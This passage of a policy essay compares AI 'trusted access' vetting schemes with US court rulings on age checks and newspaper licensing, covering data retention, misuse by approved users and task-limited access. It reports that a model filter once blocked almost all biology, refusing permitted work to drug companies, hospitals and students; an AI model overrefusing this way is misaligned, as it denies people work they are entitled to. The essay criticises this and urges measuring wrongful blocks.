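In its most recent decision on identity checks, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law by six votes to three. The law required websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of the sites' material was sexual and harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see most of that material. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do it, and that the burden on adults was therefore incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, wanted a much stricter test, because adults had to hand over personal information to see lawful speech and could not be sure where that information would end up.

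The decision supports the basic idea of trusted access, since the same material may be fit for one person and not for another, and nothing in a request shows who is asking. But a Texas website checks only a visitor's date of birth, while a trusted access scheme examines a person's job, employer and purpose. The information also differs, because the law could treat the Texas material as unprotected for children, whereas answers about toxins or software flaws are not unlawful for any particular class of reader.

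Texas also barred the websites from keeping visitors' identifying information after the check. Under trusted access, by contrast, the company keeps more data. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page told customers whose contracts promised no data storage to set up a separate workspace with storage turned on if they wanted to join.

The company has a good reason for this, because an attacker can steal an approved account and an approved employee can turn criminal. Trusted access has fewer filters to stop either one, so the company has to catch some misuse after the model answers instead of blocking it beforehand. The burden is greatest for people with reason to hide. A researcher who takes apart spyware that a government has used on journalists, for example, might not want to give their name, their employer and a record of their work to a company that vets some of its users with US officials.

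Anthropic plans to address this by storing the data on the customer's own cloud servers, where by default the customer would do any human review. It said in September that it would introduce the change in phases from the autumn for enterprise customers. Freelancers and students, who have no such servers, would still have to trust Anthropic.

### The choice without a licence

Defenders of trusted access can reply that it leaves nobody worse off. Without it, Anthropic would have to apply the broad filter to everyone or keep its strongest models to itself, as it mostly did with Mythos Preview. A student who can't join can still use Fable 5.

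Lakewood made a similar argument to the Supreme Court, saying that if it could ban all newsracks from its pavements, it should be able to take the milder step of permitting some. Brennan rejected this, even assuming a total ban would be lawful, because a mayor who picks among newspapers can reward friends and punish critics, while a ban treats every newspaper alike.

Brennan's answer shows that, for AI, the reply justifies having a vetting scheme but does not excuse vague criteria or unexplained refusals. Vetting can tell apart people whom a filter cannot, and in the example above it let 3,920 testers work. A developer can clarify its criteria and explain its refusals without admitting more attackers.

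The developer can also reduce the number of people who need a licence by allowing a specific task instead of approving specific people. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes for a human to review, now runs on Mythos 5.1, so a company can use the stronger model to find bugs without getting access to a general-purpose hacking assistant. The protection is incomplete, because anybody can submit open-source code that other people rely on. But a tool that only reviews code and proposes fixes is less useful to an attacker than a model that will also write the exploit.

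The reply also leaves out that licensing can weaken the pressure on a developer to narrow its filter. When Fable 5 blocked almost all biology, drug companies, hospitals and students all had the same complaint, and Anthropic narrowed the filter within two months. Once the largest customers have their own access, the people still behind the filter are the ones the company can most easily ignore. A developer that runs a trusted access scheme should therefore measure wrongful blocks separately for people outside it, and keep narrowing the public filter for them.
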